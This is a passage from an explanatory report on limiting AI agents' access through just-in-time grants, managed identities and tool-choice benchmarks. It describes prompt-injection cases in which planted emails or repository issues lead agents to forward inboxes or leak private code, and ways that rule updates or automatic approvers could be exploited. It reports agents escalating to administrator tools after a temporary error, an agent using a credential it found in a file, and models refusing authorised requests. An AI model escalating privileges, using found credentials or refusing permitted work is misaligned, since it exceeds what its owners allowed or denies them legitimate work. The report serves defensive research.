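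However, the researchers got the perfect score after adding the missing details to any vague tasks. With the original wording, only 71 of the 100 tasks ran without a question to the user. One vague task asked the agent to update next month's rent payment without giving the new rent. Sharma and colleagues treat ambiguity as a separate problem, since OAuth grants too much even when the request is clear. They are right about OAuth, but a user who makes a vague request still has to clarify it.

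PAuth suggests that the agent rewrite a vague request and ask the user to confirm the new text. The defence then depends partly on the user reading that text, and PAuth assumes that users carefully review every task they submit. It also requires each service to run a language model and to see the whole request, including the parts meant for other companies.

### Narrowing access as the agent works

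Other designs put a program between the agent and its tools, so existing services don't have to change. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a language model writes rules for each task that specify which tools the agent may use and what values it may give them. Ordinary software then enforces the rules.

In their example, a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice. At first the rules allow only a search for that email. In the email, Alice asks for a summary of recent messages, posted to the user's Slack account, so the model proposes adding tools for reading mail and posting to Slack. Once the agent has found the user's Slack name, the model limits posting to that name. A program called a solver compares the old and new rules mathematically. Changes that narrow access take effect at once, while changes that expand it wait for approval.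 If a later message tells the agent to forward the inbox to a stranger, the agent can't do so unless someone approves the email-sending tool.

Progent reduced the success rate of injected attacks from 39.9% to 1.0% on the AgentDojo benchmark and from 70.3% to 3.9% on another, ASB. Shi and colleagues ran these tests with every expansion of the rules approved automatically, to imitate a careless user, so the improvement came from the rules the model wrote. When a person reviewed the initial rules and every expansion, the attack success rate fell to zero. Only 6% of the rule changes were expansions, so the reviewer had few decisions to make.

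*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete rules, and that hostile text in a tool's results could lead the update mechanism to loosen those rules. The solver can detect that new rules are looser, but it can't determine whether the task justifies the change.

*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) relies less on a model's judgement. The agent submits a plan listing its tool calls, and a solver adds up the operations each OAuth scope allows and looks for the set of scopes that covers every call with the lowest total. Choosing the narrowest scope for each call separately can give a higher total. Suppose one call needs either scope A, which allows three operations, or scope C, which allows five, and another call needs either scope B, which allows four, or scope C. Choosing separately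 gives A and B, for a total of seven, while C alone covers both calls with five. Such overlaps are common. In Google Calendar, for example, 24 of 37 operations are available through more than one route.

The user can then refuse the new scopes or allow them once, for the session, or always. The agent receives only a session token, and MiniScope adds the real credentials as it forwards each call. If an email tells the agent to delete the message after replying, the agent's new plan needs full mailbox access, and the user sees an odd request for it. MiniScope can't stop an injected instruction that needs only the scopes already granted. MiniScope added 1–6% to the agent's running time.

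*AgenTRIM* (Betser, Bose and colleagues, 2026) adjusts an agent's access to tools at every step. It first lists the agent's tools and marks those that change anything as high-risk. During a run, read-only tools normally stay available, while a high-risk tool becomes available only for a step that calls for it, after another language model has approved the call. The researchers tested this on 97 AgentDojo tasks and 629 versions with planted instructions. Attacks succeeded less often than with the benchmark's own defences, and the agent completed more tasks than it did without protection. For several other defences, the researchers used figures from earlier papers instead of running the systems themselves.

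Leaving read access open keeps the agent useful but does little for privacy, since an agent asked to rename a file could still read the user's mail. The approving model also isn't fully isolated from an attacker, because it evaluates each call using a progress summary that draws on what the tools returned.

### Access to things an agent acquires

A task can also create access that didn't exist when the agent made its request. An agent may rent a server, open an account or start another agent, and each of these can come with credentials. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes an agent with permission to spend $20 on one isolated, read-only computer. The purchase passes every check on price, payment and delivery, but the computer comes with an administrator's credential, which gives the agent far more power than its owner intended.

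A spending limit wouldn't stop an agent from acquiring free resources. In another of their examples, an agent allowed only one active helper signs up for four free ones under different names. A refund may not end an agent's access either, because it can return the money without cancelling the credential.

Zhu and Wang propose quarantining each new resource an agent acquires. A broker, a program between the agent and the provider, receives the resource and checks the provider's records to determine what powers it actually carries. The broker activates the resource only if those powers, combined with the ones the agent already has, stay within the task's limits. In tests on prepared sequences of events, the system accepted all 20 safe sequences and rejected all 40 unsafe ones. In another test with Docker, which runs programs in isolated containers, both safe cases finished and none of the 16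 unsafe ones started a container without authorisation.

Every purchase has to go through the broker, which needs accurate records from the provider. Zhu and Wang examined five existing sources of such information, divided into 32 units, and found that no single unit supplied everything the broker would need.

### Elastic least privilege

In most of these systems, the agent has no reason to ask for less access, because a large grant has no more drawbacks for it than a small one. In October 2026, Parkinson and colleagues proposed elastic least privilege, which would put a price on extra access. They have not trialled it, but they illustrate it with a short simulation of the GitHub coding assistant, using numbers they chose to make its behaviour visible.

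| Part | Meaning | In the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Access the agent always holds, free of charge | Reading issues in two public repositories |
| Envelope | The most it can obtain without a change of policy | Reading and writing code in all 50 repositories, and opening pull requests |
| Ceiling | Operations and combinations it can never have | Deletion, administrative changes, and three dangerous properties together |
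| Lease | The time limit on extra access | 60 minutes for reading, 20 for writing |
| Budget | An allowance that extra access uses up | 600 units, refilled at 5 a minute |

Each extra permission has a weight of 1 for reading, 3 for writing or 9 for administering. The score per minute is the total weight of the extra permissions multiplied by 1/(1 − φ), where φ is the share of the forbidden combination that the session already has. That combination follows Meta's Rule of Two and consists of exposure to untrusted text, access to sensitive data, and the ability to change things or communicate externally.

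| Dangerous properties | φ | Multiplier | Reading, per minute | Writing, per minute | Administering, per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| One | 1/3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 13.5 |
| Two | 2/3 | 3 | 3 | 9 | 27 |
| Three | 1 | Infinite | Refused | Refused | Refused |

The session keeps a property even after the agent gives up the permission that introduced it. Repeated requests also raise the price, but the increase shrinks over time.

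In the simulation, a user asks the agent to fix a failing build in a public repository. The public issues have already exposed the agent to untrusted text, so the multiplier starts at 1.5. The agent reads the code for six minutes at 1.5 units a minute, which uses 9 units. It then requests write access, and the ability to change things raises the multiplier to 3. Reading and writing together would use (1 + 3) × 3 = 12 units a minute, but the penalty for a second request raises this to 14. After six more minutes the agent finishes and releases both permissions, having used 9 + 84 = 93 units.

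Parkinson and colleagues compare this with requesting both permissions at the start and keeping them for 20 minutes, which would use 240 units. Most of the saving comes from releasing the permissions early. An agent that took both at the start but released them after the same 12 minutes would have used 144 units, so reading first accounts for only 51 of the 147 units saved.

The simulation also includes an attack in which an issue in a public repository contains instructions to collect the user's private code and publish it. The agent begins requesting one private repository a minute. The session now has untrusted text and sensitive data, so the multiplier is 3. By the eighth repository the agent is using 49.3 units a minute, and its budget can't cover the ninth. The owner receives a single request for 22 private repositories during a job meant to summarise issues. When the budget runs out,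 the agent loses access to all eight. Its two attempts to open a public pull request fail because publishing would complete the forbidden combination.

The ceiling prevented this theft, as Parkinson and colleagues acknowledge, while the budget only limited how much private code the agent could hold and for how long. Even that limit is weak against a fast agent, because the number of units used depends on how long the agent holds access. By the same formulas, an agent that opened the user's 48 private repositories one after another, and released each after ten seconds, would use fewer than 170 of its 600 units. Parkinson and colleagues accept that disclosure can happen in seconds, and recommend that permissions whose misuse can't be undone be under the ceiling or require approval for each use.

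The ceiling works only if somebody has labelled the dangerous properties correctly and no stray key bypasses the issuer. It also blocks some legitimate work, such as moving private code to a public repository, unless the owner approves an exception. Agents also have no built-in tendency to conserve their budget. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues, 2026) found that labelling tools with their privilege, without enforcing a budget, reduced over-privileged choices by up to 19.3 percentage points but on most models mainly delayed them.

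### Can anyone know what a task will need?

All these designs assume that a person or program can tell what access a task needs when the agent asks for it. The email from Alice shows why this is hard. Nobody could have known that the job involved Slack until the agent opened the email, and by then the agent had read text that an attacker could have written.

*Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes a system for coding agents that predicts what access a task needs before the agent reads any repository text or tool output, then uses the prediction as a ceiling for the whole task. Sub-agents can receive only part of that access. An attacker who plants text in the repository can't influence the prediction, but the prediction also can't account for anything the agent discovers there. Progent decides access later and needs an approver to separate genuine discoveries from planted ones. *Threat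 Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* notes that nobody has tested how well such separation and run-time checks work in software repositories, where ordinary documentation often contains real commands.

Some tasks don't have a single smallest set of permissions. A service might offer one scope for reading every calendar and another for reading and editing one calendar. Either would let an agent check a meeting time, but neither includes all of the other's permissions. MiniScope's solver chooses between such sets by counting operations, which doesn't measure how much harm each could do. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026), which examines how well published tables of scopes fit an order from narrow to broad, notes that MiniScope's designers don't discuss whether several sets could tie for the fewest operations.

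Language models also make mistakes when predicting what access a task needs. When Zhu and colleagues asked models to choose the smallest set of scopes, proprietary models reached 70–83% optimality and open ones 20–34%. Newer models may do better. *PRISM* (2026) predicted whether a tool was necessary with 88.7% accuracy. If errors were independent, a task that needed five such predictions would get all five right 55% of the time. The system cut the access attached to each role by 78.3%, and the agents completed 78.2% of their tasks.

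Overestimating the access a task needs leaves the agent with some excess access, while underestimating it stops legitimate work. *SudoBench* (2026) shows that an agent can also stop legitimate work by refusing requests it has permission to carry out. The benchmark gave models pairs of requests, one to carry out and one to refuse. When labels showed where each piece of text came from, the models refused 91.2% of the requests they should have refused, and carried out 58.0% of the requests they should have carried out. When the models also received the rest of the authorisation information, including a list of the agent's permissions, correct refusals barely changed, at 91.8%, but the models carried out only 53.8% of the authorised requests.

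Misread permission lists explain part of this. False claims that authorisation was missing rose from 4% to 15% of the failures on authorised requests, or roughly 7 in every 100 such requests. A separate program that checks permissions wouldn't misread the list this way, which is a reason to keep the decision outside the model. Such a program wouldn't help if the permissions themselves were too narrow.

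MiniScope's 1–6% overhead suggests that computing time is a minor concern. Waiting for people is likely to matter more. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, MiniScope required confirmation for 18–60% of requests, depending on the type of user. Someone who gave an agent 50 requests a day would have to confirm 9 to 30 of them, and an agent that needed confirmation overnight would have to wait until morning.

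Owners can avoid the wait by approving requests automatically, but this can recreate standing access. If an issuer renews a one-hour token whenever the agent requests it, the agent effectively has the permission all day. The short expiry still limits how long a stolen token works, but it doesn't protect against an injected instruction, because the agent can request whatever access the attacker wants. MiniScope's "Always allow" option has the same effect after one click, and people approve most of the prompts they see anyway.

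A better automatic approver would refuse unusual requests, but the evidence so far is mixed. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* reports that Anthropic's classifier for approving agents' actions reduced the number of permission prompts but missed about nine of the 52 overeager actions in a test set (17%).

Supporters can answer much of this by pointing out that the prediction doesn't have to be right the first time. The MCP standard recommends starting with minimal scopes and requesting more when necessary. Starting with too little access delays the agent, but that is less serious than the loss of a database, which too much access can lead to. Sharma and colleagues similarly argue that PAuth's translation errors will nearly always produce an unnecessary question instead of an unauthorised payment. Many tasks are also clear from the start, and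 Progent still reduced attacks substantially when Shi and colleagues fixed its rules at the beginning and never updated them. The reply is weakest for agents that work unattended on open-ended jobs, because they often request more access and nobody is there to judge the requests.

### What measurement would settle it

The published tests can't show how often predictions fail in everyday work. Zhu and colleagues used requests written by language models, because real ones are rarely public and raise privacy problems. Sharma and colleagues adapted their tasks from a benchmark, and the tasks in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* came from the permission tables themselves.

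A more useful test would replay real requests from working agents, once under just-in-time grants and once under the best fixed role an administrator could design for the same agent. It would record completed tasks, wrongly refused access, questions to people, waiting time and successful attacks. It would also record authority-time, Parkinson and colleagues' term for the amount of extra access an agent holds multiplied by how long it holds it.

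*Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?* uses 120 command-line tasks for which people have reviewed the necessary permissions. Programs check whether the agent can still finish the task and whether an attack succeeds.

If just-in-time grants sharply reduced authority-time and successful attacks while agents completed nearly as many tasks, the case for them would be strong even with imperfect predictions. If a good fixed role did almost as well, the added complexity would be hard to justify for that agent. The test would have to run for months, because owners who tire of permission requests may gradually grant permanent access more often, and a short trial would miss the resulting rise in authority-time.

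## The view that every agent needs a managed identity of its own

A program that issues just-in-time grants has to identify the agent making each request. It can't do this if several agents share an account, or if an agent signs in as its user. Supporters of managed identities therefore want every agent to have its own account and credentials, with a named person responsible for them from creation to removal.

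Suppose the hotel's five agents, which handle guest support, room prices, invoices, marketing and housekeeping, share one service account. Overnight, 300 bookings disappear. The booking system's log lists the same account for every change, so the hotel can't tell which agent deleted them. If it suspects the marketing agent, it can't restrict that agent's access without also restricting the other four agents' access, and cancelling the account's key would also stop the guest support agent.

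Sharing an account also creates excess access. If five agents each need ten permissions that the others don't, the shared account has to hold 50, and every agent has 40 it doesn't need. Giving each agent its own account with ten permissions would remove this excess, though the total granted would still be 50. Separate accounts work only if the agents can't read each other's keys.

Letting an agent borrow a person's credentials causes similar problems. *Back to the Future*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in August 2026, compares the practice to sharing a password, which security staff have warned against for decades. The harm is greatest where an organisation must prove who did something, as with payments and health records. Borrowing also ties the agent to one employee, so when that person leaves, the company has to stop the agent or keep a former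 employee's account open. NIST recommends that agents have their own identifiers, credentials and permissions, linked to the identity of the user or system operating them.

### From registration to retirement

A managed identity needs attention for as long as the agent exists. For the hotel's support agent, the work might look like this:

| Stage | What the hotel does | What can happen otherwise |
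|---|---|---|
| Registration | Records the agent, its purpose and the systems it uses | Nobody can list the hotel's agents |
| Ownership | Makes the front-desk manager responsible for it | Nobody knows whether an old account is safe to close |
| Issue | Gives it credentials that no other agent uses | Agents share keys |
| Rotation | Replaces its credentials regularly and after any suspected leak | A stolen key works for years |
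| Review | Removes permissions it no longer needs | Permissions accumulate |
| Retirement | Closes the account and cancels its credentials and tokens | A forgotten account keeps its access |

For the first stage, the guidance from the six cyber security agencies tells developers to give each agent unique keys or certificates, keep a trusted registry, and deny access to any key outside it, according to *What the NSA Agentic AI Advisory Actually Requires*. On ownership, the commentator Surace told Enterprise Security Tech that a person should approve what each agent can do, which systems it can access and what risks it may take.

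Companies already do much of this identity management for employees, but agents come and go faster. Infosys' *Enterprise AI identity and access architecture* points out that an agent may run for only minutes, act for several people within one task, and pass work to sub-agents. Manual reviews and request forms can't keep up, so companies would need software to open and close agents' accounts. A standard called SCIM (System for Cross-domain Identity Management) already lets one system create, update and remove accounts in others.

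A 2026 survey by the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, suggests that most organisations neglect to rotate their machine credentials. ITPro's *Agent identity governance can't keeping up with adoption rates* reports that 92% of those surveyed don't replace them on a 90-day cycle. Some 59% replace fewer than half of them each quarter, and 15% don't know how often they do. The usual reason for not replacing them was fear of breaking something that depended on the old key. The number of non-human identities was growing in 76% of the organisations, and 74% were deploying AI systems that needed credentials. No single safeguard for agents, such as approvals or audit trails, was in use at more than 40% of the organisations.

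ITPro doesn't give a sample size or name a sponsor, so these percentages are only a rough guide. They also don't cover ownership or retirement. The best evidence on retirement is indirect. GitGuardian found that most keys leaked in 2022 still worked in January 2026.

### Identity without a stored secret

Rotation is hard mainly because somebody has to store each key and later find every copy of it. Putting the keys in a vault doesn't fully solve this, because the agent then needs a key to the vault. Workload identity avoids the problem by having the platform that runs a program certify the program's identity.

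The best-known standard for this is SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone. An administrator first registers a rule, for example that the support agent is the program started from a particular software package on the hotel's servers. When the agent starts, a separate service uses the operating system or cloud platform to check what is running. If the result matches the rule, the service issues a short-lived certificate in the agent's name and renews it automatically, so nobody has to put a key in a configuration file or schedule its rotation.

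This check identifies the program but does not cover what the model has read. An agent following instructions from a stranger's email is still the same program, so it gets the same certificate. Workload identity also suits servers better than developers' laptops, as Ganesan notes, and it does not provide for a person's approval.

Many services accept OAuth tokens instead of certificates, and anyone who copies a bearer token can use it. The OAuth extension Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP) ties each token to a private key held by the agent's software. The software signs every request with that key, and the service rejects the token without a matching signature. With DPoP, the thieves who copied Drift's tokens would have needed the private keys too, which would have helped only if Salesloft had kept the keys somewhere the thieves couldn't reach, such as in secure hardware.

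### Naming the user and the agent together

A service that receives only the user's token, or only the agent's, has an incomplete record of who acted. OAuth token exchange, an internet standard from 2020, lets one token name both the person the agent is acting for (the subject) and the agent (the actor).

Suppose Maria, a receptionist, asks the support agent to move a booking. The agent's software sends Maria's token and its own to the hotel's authorization server, the program that issues tokens. The server returns a new token for the booking system that names Maria as the subject and the agent as the actor, with a scope that covers only date changes. The booking system can now record both names.

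The booking system can also apply both sets of limits. If U is the set of permissions Maria has, A the set the agent has, and S the set the token covers, the system should allow only U ∩ A ∩ S, the permissions in all three. If Maria may change dates and give refunds, while the agent may change dates and edit prices, the agent can change dates for her but do nothing else. This prevents a junior clerk from getting a refund approved through an agent with more permissions, and prevents an administrator's agent from gaining all of the administrator's permissions. Token exchange identifies the user and the agent, but the hotel's software still has to enforce this rule. If an agent adjusts room prices every night without anyone's request, there is no subject, so only the agent's own limits apply.

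### Delegation chains that only narrow

The support agent may pass part of Maria's request to a sub-agent, which may call another. Each agent's permissions should be a subset of those held by the agent that called it. No agent later in the chain can then do anything that Maria's original delegation didn't allow.

A booking system at the end of the chain needs evidence that every agent followed the rule. An article from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, proposes that each delegation carry a signed record of who authorised whom, when, and with what scope. The booking system could check all the signatures without consulting a central registry. This would be fast, but the system could accept a delegation that Maria had cancelled a minute earlier, so the records would have to expire quickly.

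Permissions are harder to compare when the chain crosses companies, because each issuer names its own scopes. A service can't easily tell whether another company's "documents.view" is narrower than its own "files:read". An extension called Rich Authorization Requests replaces such labels with structured descriptions of permitted actions, but both companies still have to agree on what the descriptions mean.

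Zhou and colleagues describe a 2025 proposal by South and colleagues, *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, that adds agent-specific credentials and metadata to OAuth and to OpenID Connect, the sign-in standard built on OAuth. A service could then check what a user had delegated to an agent, and an auditor could trace the chain of delegation afterwards. The OpenID Foundation, which maintains OpenID Connect, still lists repeated delegation and the narrowing of scopes along the way as unsolved problems. Its white paper *Identity Management for Agentic AI* concludes that existing frameworks can handle simple agent scenarios, but that highly autonomous agents raise longer-term questions about delegated authority.

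### Drafts at the IETF

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the OAuth standards, has several relevant drafts in progress. Ganesan describes five:

| Draft | What it would add |
|---|---|
| AIMS (AI Identity Management System) | One model for agents that combines workload identity, OAuth and security alerts shared between services |
| ID-JAG (Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant) | A way for a company's sign-in service to decide which applications an agent may reach |
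| AAuth | A signing key for each agent, which signs every request |
| PTV (Prove-Transform-Verify) | An identity tied to a security chip's evidence about the agent's model and policy |
| Condition-bounded credentials | Keys in a device's security chip that work only while a verified user is present |

Providers of company sign-in services have already adopted ID-JAG for agents, and MCP uses it where a company manages its employees' connections. An administrator can therefore cut off an agent's access to an application from one place. But ID-JAG relies on the user's login session and carries no evidence about where the agent is running or how well it protects its key. AIMS treats agents as ordinary workloads and doesn't connect their keys to a particular device or to a person's approval.

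### The Agent Authenticator

Ganesan's Agent Authenticator, proposed in November 2026, is meant to fill these gaps. It is modelled on passkeys, which let people sign in with a private key that often stays inside a phone's or laptop's secure hardware. The browser lets each passkey work only on its own site. An agent can't use passkeys by itself because each sign-in requires a gesture from a person, such as a fingerprint.

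In Ganesan's design, a separate program called the authenticator holds the agent's private keys in secure hardware, with a different key for each service. The model never receives a key. The software running the agent supplies the service's address from the live network connection, so a deceived model can't obtain a signature for one site and use it on another.

The user sets limits in a mandate, a signed statement of what the agent may do. Suppose a developer wants an agent to maintain one software package:

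1. The authenticator creates a key for the package registry and displays a plain-language draft of the mandate on the developer's phone. The draft lists the permitted services and actions, the actions that need fresh approval, and an expiry date.
2. The developer signs the mandate with an ordinary passkey, and the registry stores it with the agent's public key.
3. For a routine request, the authenticator checks the mandate and signs. The registry checks the signature and the mandate for itself, then issues a short-lived token tied to the agent's key.
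4. When the agent wants to publish a new version, the developer's phone displays that specific action. The developer's approval covers it once and can't be reused.

If the mandate allows the agent to delegate, a sub-agent's mandate must fall within the agent's own in services, actions and duration. The authenticator also logs every request it signs or refuses. Each log entry depends mathematically on the one before it, so deleting an entry leaves a detectable gap.

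Ganesan compares the design with five incidents and expects that it would have blocked three and contained two. Ganesan counts the Nx attack as blocked because there would have been no keys on disk to steal. These judgements are based on incident reports, since nobody has built the full system. Ganesan counts the GitHub demonstration as contained, but the protection would come from a mandate that named only certain repositories. If the user signed a mandate for all of them, the agent could still publish private code, even with a secure identity.

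The hardware protects keys from copying, but most desktop operating systems can't prove which program asked for a signature. An attacker with administrator access could therefore defeat the check. The design also depends on developers reading what they sign and on services accepting mandates. If a service doesn't accept them, the authenticator could fetch ordinary tokens and keep them away from the model, but this would provide weaker assurance.

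### How far the standards have got

In February 2026, NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence proposed a project to demonstrate agent identity with existing standards. The proposal, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), listed OAuth, OpenID Connect, SPIFFE, SCIM and MCP among the candidates. The center planned to build working examples in its laboratories with commercial products and publish a practice guide. It also asked for advice on basic questions, including whether an agent's identity should be permanent or last for one task, and how to establish least privilege when nobody can fully predict what an agent will need to do.

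*Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that the consultation closed on 2 April with over 600 formal responses. NCCoE has since released a summary of the comments and now accepts feedback continuously, according to its page *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. ("SI" stands for superintelligence, the term a September executive order requires federal agencies to use instead of "AI".) On 15 September, NIST (2026) finalised separate guidelines on protecting tokens. *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* (Jadhav, 2026) reports that they cover how to issue, verify and revoke tokens. A post on design principles, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), followed on 27 October. In the programme for a conference on 10 November, Galluzzo still described the demonstration as planned.

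Doug Cossa, a US intelligence official, said in August that the government also had no unified system for establishing the identity of its own AI agents across agencies, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

NCCoE's first project will cover agents inside organisations and leave out those from untrusted outside sources. A hotel can register its own support agent, but it has no control over the assistant a guest uses to book a room. If the guest has given that assistant a password, the hotel may not be able to tell the assistant from the guest. The FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, is working on credentials that would link a personal agent to its user, but NIST says this work is in its early phases. NIST adds that people will keep sharing passwords with agents unless the secure method is also easy.

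### Flaws in the sign-in systems agents already use

Zhou and colleagues tested OAuth sign-in on 119 MCP servers and confirmed 325 flaws, an average of 2.7 per server. The most widespread kind, found on 115 of the servers, involved registration, the step at which software first obtains an identity.

All 119 servers let new client software register itself automatically, which is convenient because many different programs connect to MCP servers. During registration, the software gives a return address where the server should send a one-time code after a user approves access. On 114 servers (95.8%), anyone could register with any return address. An attacker could enter their own address and send a victim a link to the server's real sign-in page. If the victim approved the request, the attacker would receive the code and could exchange it for a token that gives access to the victim's account.

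A careful victim might notice a strange return address, but 72 servers (60.5%) didn't display the address. On 81 servers, the researchers could also weaken or remove a check called PKCE, which ensures that only the program that started a sign-in can use the code. Another 18 servers had flaws in how they passed a user's authorisation on to a further service. The researchers avoided taking over real accounts, and their reports to vendors led to nine entries in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.

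These rates may not apply to all MCP servers. Zhou and colleagues began with 2,428 that used OAuth, kept the 1,118 that advertised automatic registration, and removed duplicates and those they couldn't test. They excluded 316 because of strict company access controls, so the final sample probably leaves out many better-protected servers. Even so, the results show that a registered identity can be worthless, because if a server accepts a registration from anybody, under any name, its records don't establish who is behind a request. Zhou and colleagues recommend restricting return addresses and moving to a newer method in which the software's identity comes from a document on its maker's website.

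### Known agents with too much access

An agent can have its own account, a responsible owner and a fresh certificate and still hold far more access than it needs. AWS's starter toolkit created roles for agents that were separate from any employee's account, but Unit 42 found that these roles reached across the customer's whole AWS account. NIST accepts that moving to modern protocols doesn't automatically solve the problem of broad access. David Forbes of BLOCK VECTOR Technologies replied to NIST's post with a paper titled *Identity Is Not Authority*.

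An agent may also bypass its own identity by using someone else's key. At PocketOS, the agent found an account token in a file, and Railway accepted it. A carefully managed account for the agent would not have stopped that request. NIST warns that even an agent with strictly limited permissions may look for forgotten credentials.

Supporters reply that least privilege depends on identity, which was never meant to replace it. An administrator can't narrow one agent's permissions, trace its actions or cancel its access until the agent has its own account. SpruceID, an identity company that submitted comments to NIST, proposes that an agent needing more access send a self-contained request to a person or another authorised agent. The recipient can judge the request properly only if they know which agent sent it.

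This reply is convincing, but the three benefits protect against different things. Tracing an action helps after the damage is done. Cancelling access can end a ten-day theft like the one at Drift, but it is too slow to stop a nine-second deletion. Only narrower permissions, which somebody still has to choose, could prevent that deletion.

Separate identities also create more accounts to neglect. A company that replaces one shared account with 1,000 individual ones, and never reviews or closes them, may end up with more forgotten access than before. Accounts that expire unless their owner renews them, as Ganesan's mandates do, would reduce this risk. The case for separate identities is strongest where a company runs many agents with different jobs, because the separation by itself removes surplus access. The case is much weaker for a single coding agent on a laptop if the agent can still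 read all the developer's keys.

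## The view that agents must be trained to choose less powerful tools

Even with narrow permissions and managed identities, agents will keep some access they don't need. Supporters of this view conclude that agents must learn not to use it. The PocketOS agent, for example, used a token it had found in an unrelated file.

Permissions also don't determine which permitted action an agent picks. Parkinson and colleagues give the example of an agent that has to change one employee's manager in a company's records. Three of its tools make the change through the normal process, with validation and an audit log. Three other tools are more powerful and would also work, including one that uses master credentials to update every directory in the company. If the agent sometimes needs the more powerful tools for other tasks, an administrator can't remove them without blocking those tasks, so the agent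 has to choose the less powerful tool itself.

### Why an agent might choose the more powerful tool

A powerful tool often looks more likely to work, partly because it needs less information. *FORTIS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes an email system with one tool that counts the messages in a folder and another that summarises the whole inbox. The counting tool requires the folder and account names. The summary tool requires no inputs, so an agent that doesn't know the folder's name can still use it.

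Training may strengthen this preference if it rewards only finished tasks. Suppose, hypothetically, that a narrow tool completes 90% of tasks and a broad one completes 95%. A model scored only on completion gains five percentage points by always choosing the broad tool, with no penalty for the extra access. If the narrow tool has just returned an error, its estimated chance of success might fall to 50%, which widens the gap to 45 points. Even an error unrelated to permissions could therefore push an agent toward a more powerful tool.

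### What agents do after a temporary failure

*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) measured this tendency with ToolPrivBench, a set of 544 simulated tasks released in June 2026. In each task, the agent has three standard tools and three with more power than the task needs. Any of the six can complete the task alone. Two language models checked this for every tool, and human reviewers then discarded the unclear cases.

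The first call to each standard tool returns a temporary error, such as an unavailable service, and the second call succeeds. The powerful tools work on the first call. The agent has five turns, and Yang and colleagues count its behaviour as over-privileged if it uses a powerful tool before trying all three standard ones.

In one task, a user asked the agent to enrol a student in a biology course. Qwen3-4B, a small model, first used the normal enrolment tool, which returned an error and a message to try again. The agent then switched to an administrator's tool that bypassed the enrolment rules, and reported success "via administrative override".

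Six of the eleven models in the main test chose an over-privileged tool in more than 30% of tasks. The rate was highest for Qwen3-8B, at 64.9%, and below 10% for Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5. Of GPT-5.2's 53 over-privileged choices, 48 came after errors with standard tools, 13 of them after it had tried one such tool and 35 after it had tried two. It made the other 5 immediately.

The type of excess power also mattered. Qwen3.5-397B, a much larger model, used a powerful tool too early in 45.7% of tasks where such tools bypassed a safeguard, but in 13.1% of tasks where the tools affected more people or systems than necessary.

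Parkinson and colleagues reran the benchmark with and without errors in October 2026. Qwen3-8B escalated too early in 56.6% of tasks when errors were present, and used a powerful tool in 8.1% when they were absent. Another Qwen model showed the same pattern, but Llama-3.1-8B's rate was 12.9% either way.

They also found that the benchmark's main measure can greatly understate escalation. It doesn't count cases where an agent uses a powerful tool after each standard tool has failed once, even though retrying any standard tool would have worked. By this measure, Kimi K2.5 escalated too early in 18.0% of tasks, but it used a powerful tool at some point in 87.3%.

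The benchmark is a harsh test because every standard tool fails at first and the powerful tools never fail. Its rates show how agents respond to repeated failure, and probably overstate how often they choose overly powerful tools in ordinary use.

### When the broad option is more convenient

FORTIS, a benchmark from May 2026, shows that agents can also choose overly powerful skills and tools when nothing has failed. It covers email, online shopping and file management, with 20 skills in each area and 174 tools in total. Li and colleagues assigned every skill and tool to one of five privilege levels, from observing to bulk or administrative control, but didn't show the models these levels.

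In one test, ten models received 600 requests and chose a skill for each from short descriptions. The prompt didn't mention least privilege. In another test of 1,543 requests, each model received the correct skill and its full documentation, including its limits, then chose from all the tools in that area. A model failed if it chose an option with too much power or gave no usable answer.

| Test | Lowest failure rate | Highest failure rate |
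|---|---|---|
| Choosing a skill | 35.5% (Claude Opus 4.7) | 52.7% (GPT-5.4) |
| Choosing tools for a given skill | 45.2% (Qwen 3.6-Max) | 66.6% (GPT-5.4) |

The wording of a request made more difference than the choice of model. When a request made the necessary authority fairly explicit, the models failed to choose a suitable skill 3.3–16.7% of the time. When the wording suggested a broader job than necessary, they failed 75.3–87.3% of the time. In the tool test, they failed 75.0–97.8% of the time on requests where a broader tool needed fewer inputs.

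FORTIS is good evidence that models don't minimise their access by default, but weaker evidence about how much harm would follow. Its tool test counts any tool outside the minimum set as excessive, so an unnecessary lookup counts the same as a bulk deletion. No model found the exact minimum set in more than 2.2% of the shopping tasks, which suggests the standard is very strict. A user who words a request broadly may also want the broader action.

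Li and colleagues also argue that larger models aren't reliably safer, partly because GPT-5.4 failed more often than the smaller GPT-5.4-mini in every setting. In the tool test, however, GPT-5.4 chose an overly powerful tool less often, in 43.8% of cases compared with 58.8% for GPT-5.4-mini. Its overall failure rate was higher because it also gave no usable answer in 22.8% of cases, and these counted as failures.

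Models do much better when asked directly for the narrowest option. In *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, six frontier models had to choose the permission set that added the least authority from a list in which every set was sufficient for the task. In 99.0% of 1,708 decisions, they avoided any set that allowed everything another option did and more. This suggests that models do poorly elsewhere less because they can't compare permissions than because they give the comparison low priority during ordinary work.

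Even then, the models didn't always choose the safest set. In 22.1% of decisions, another option was at least as good on all four of the study's risk measures and better on at least one. The measures were the number of operations allowed, the number of operations that changed data, the number of services within reach, and whether the set included administrative powers.

### Instructions and labels

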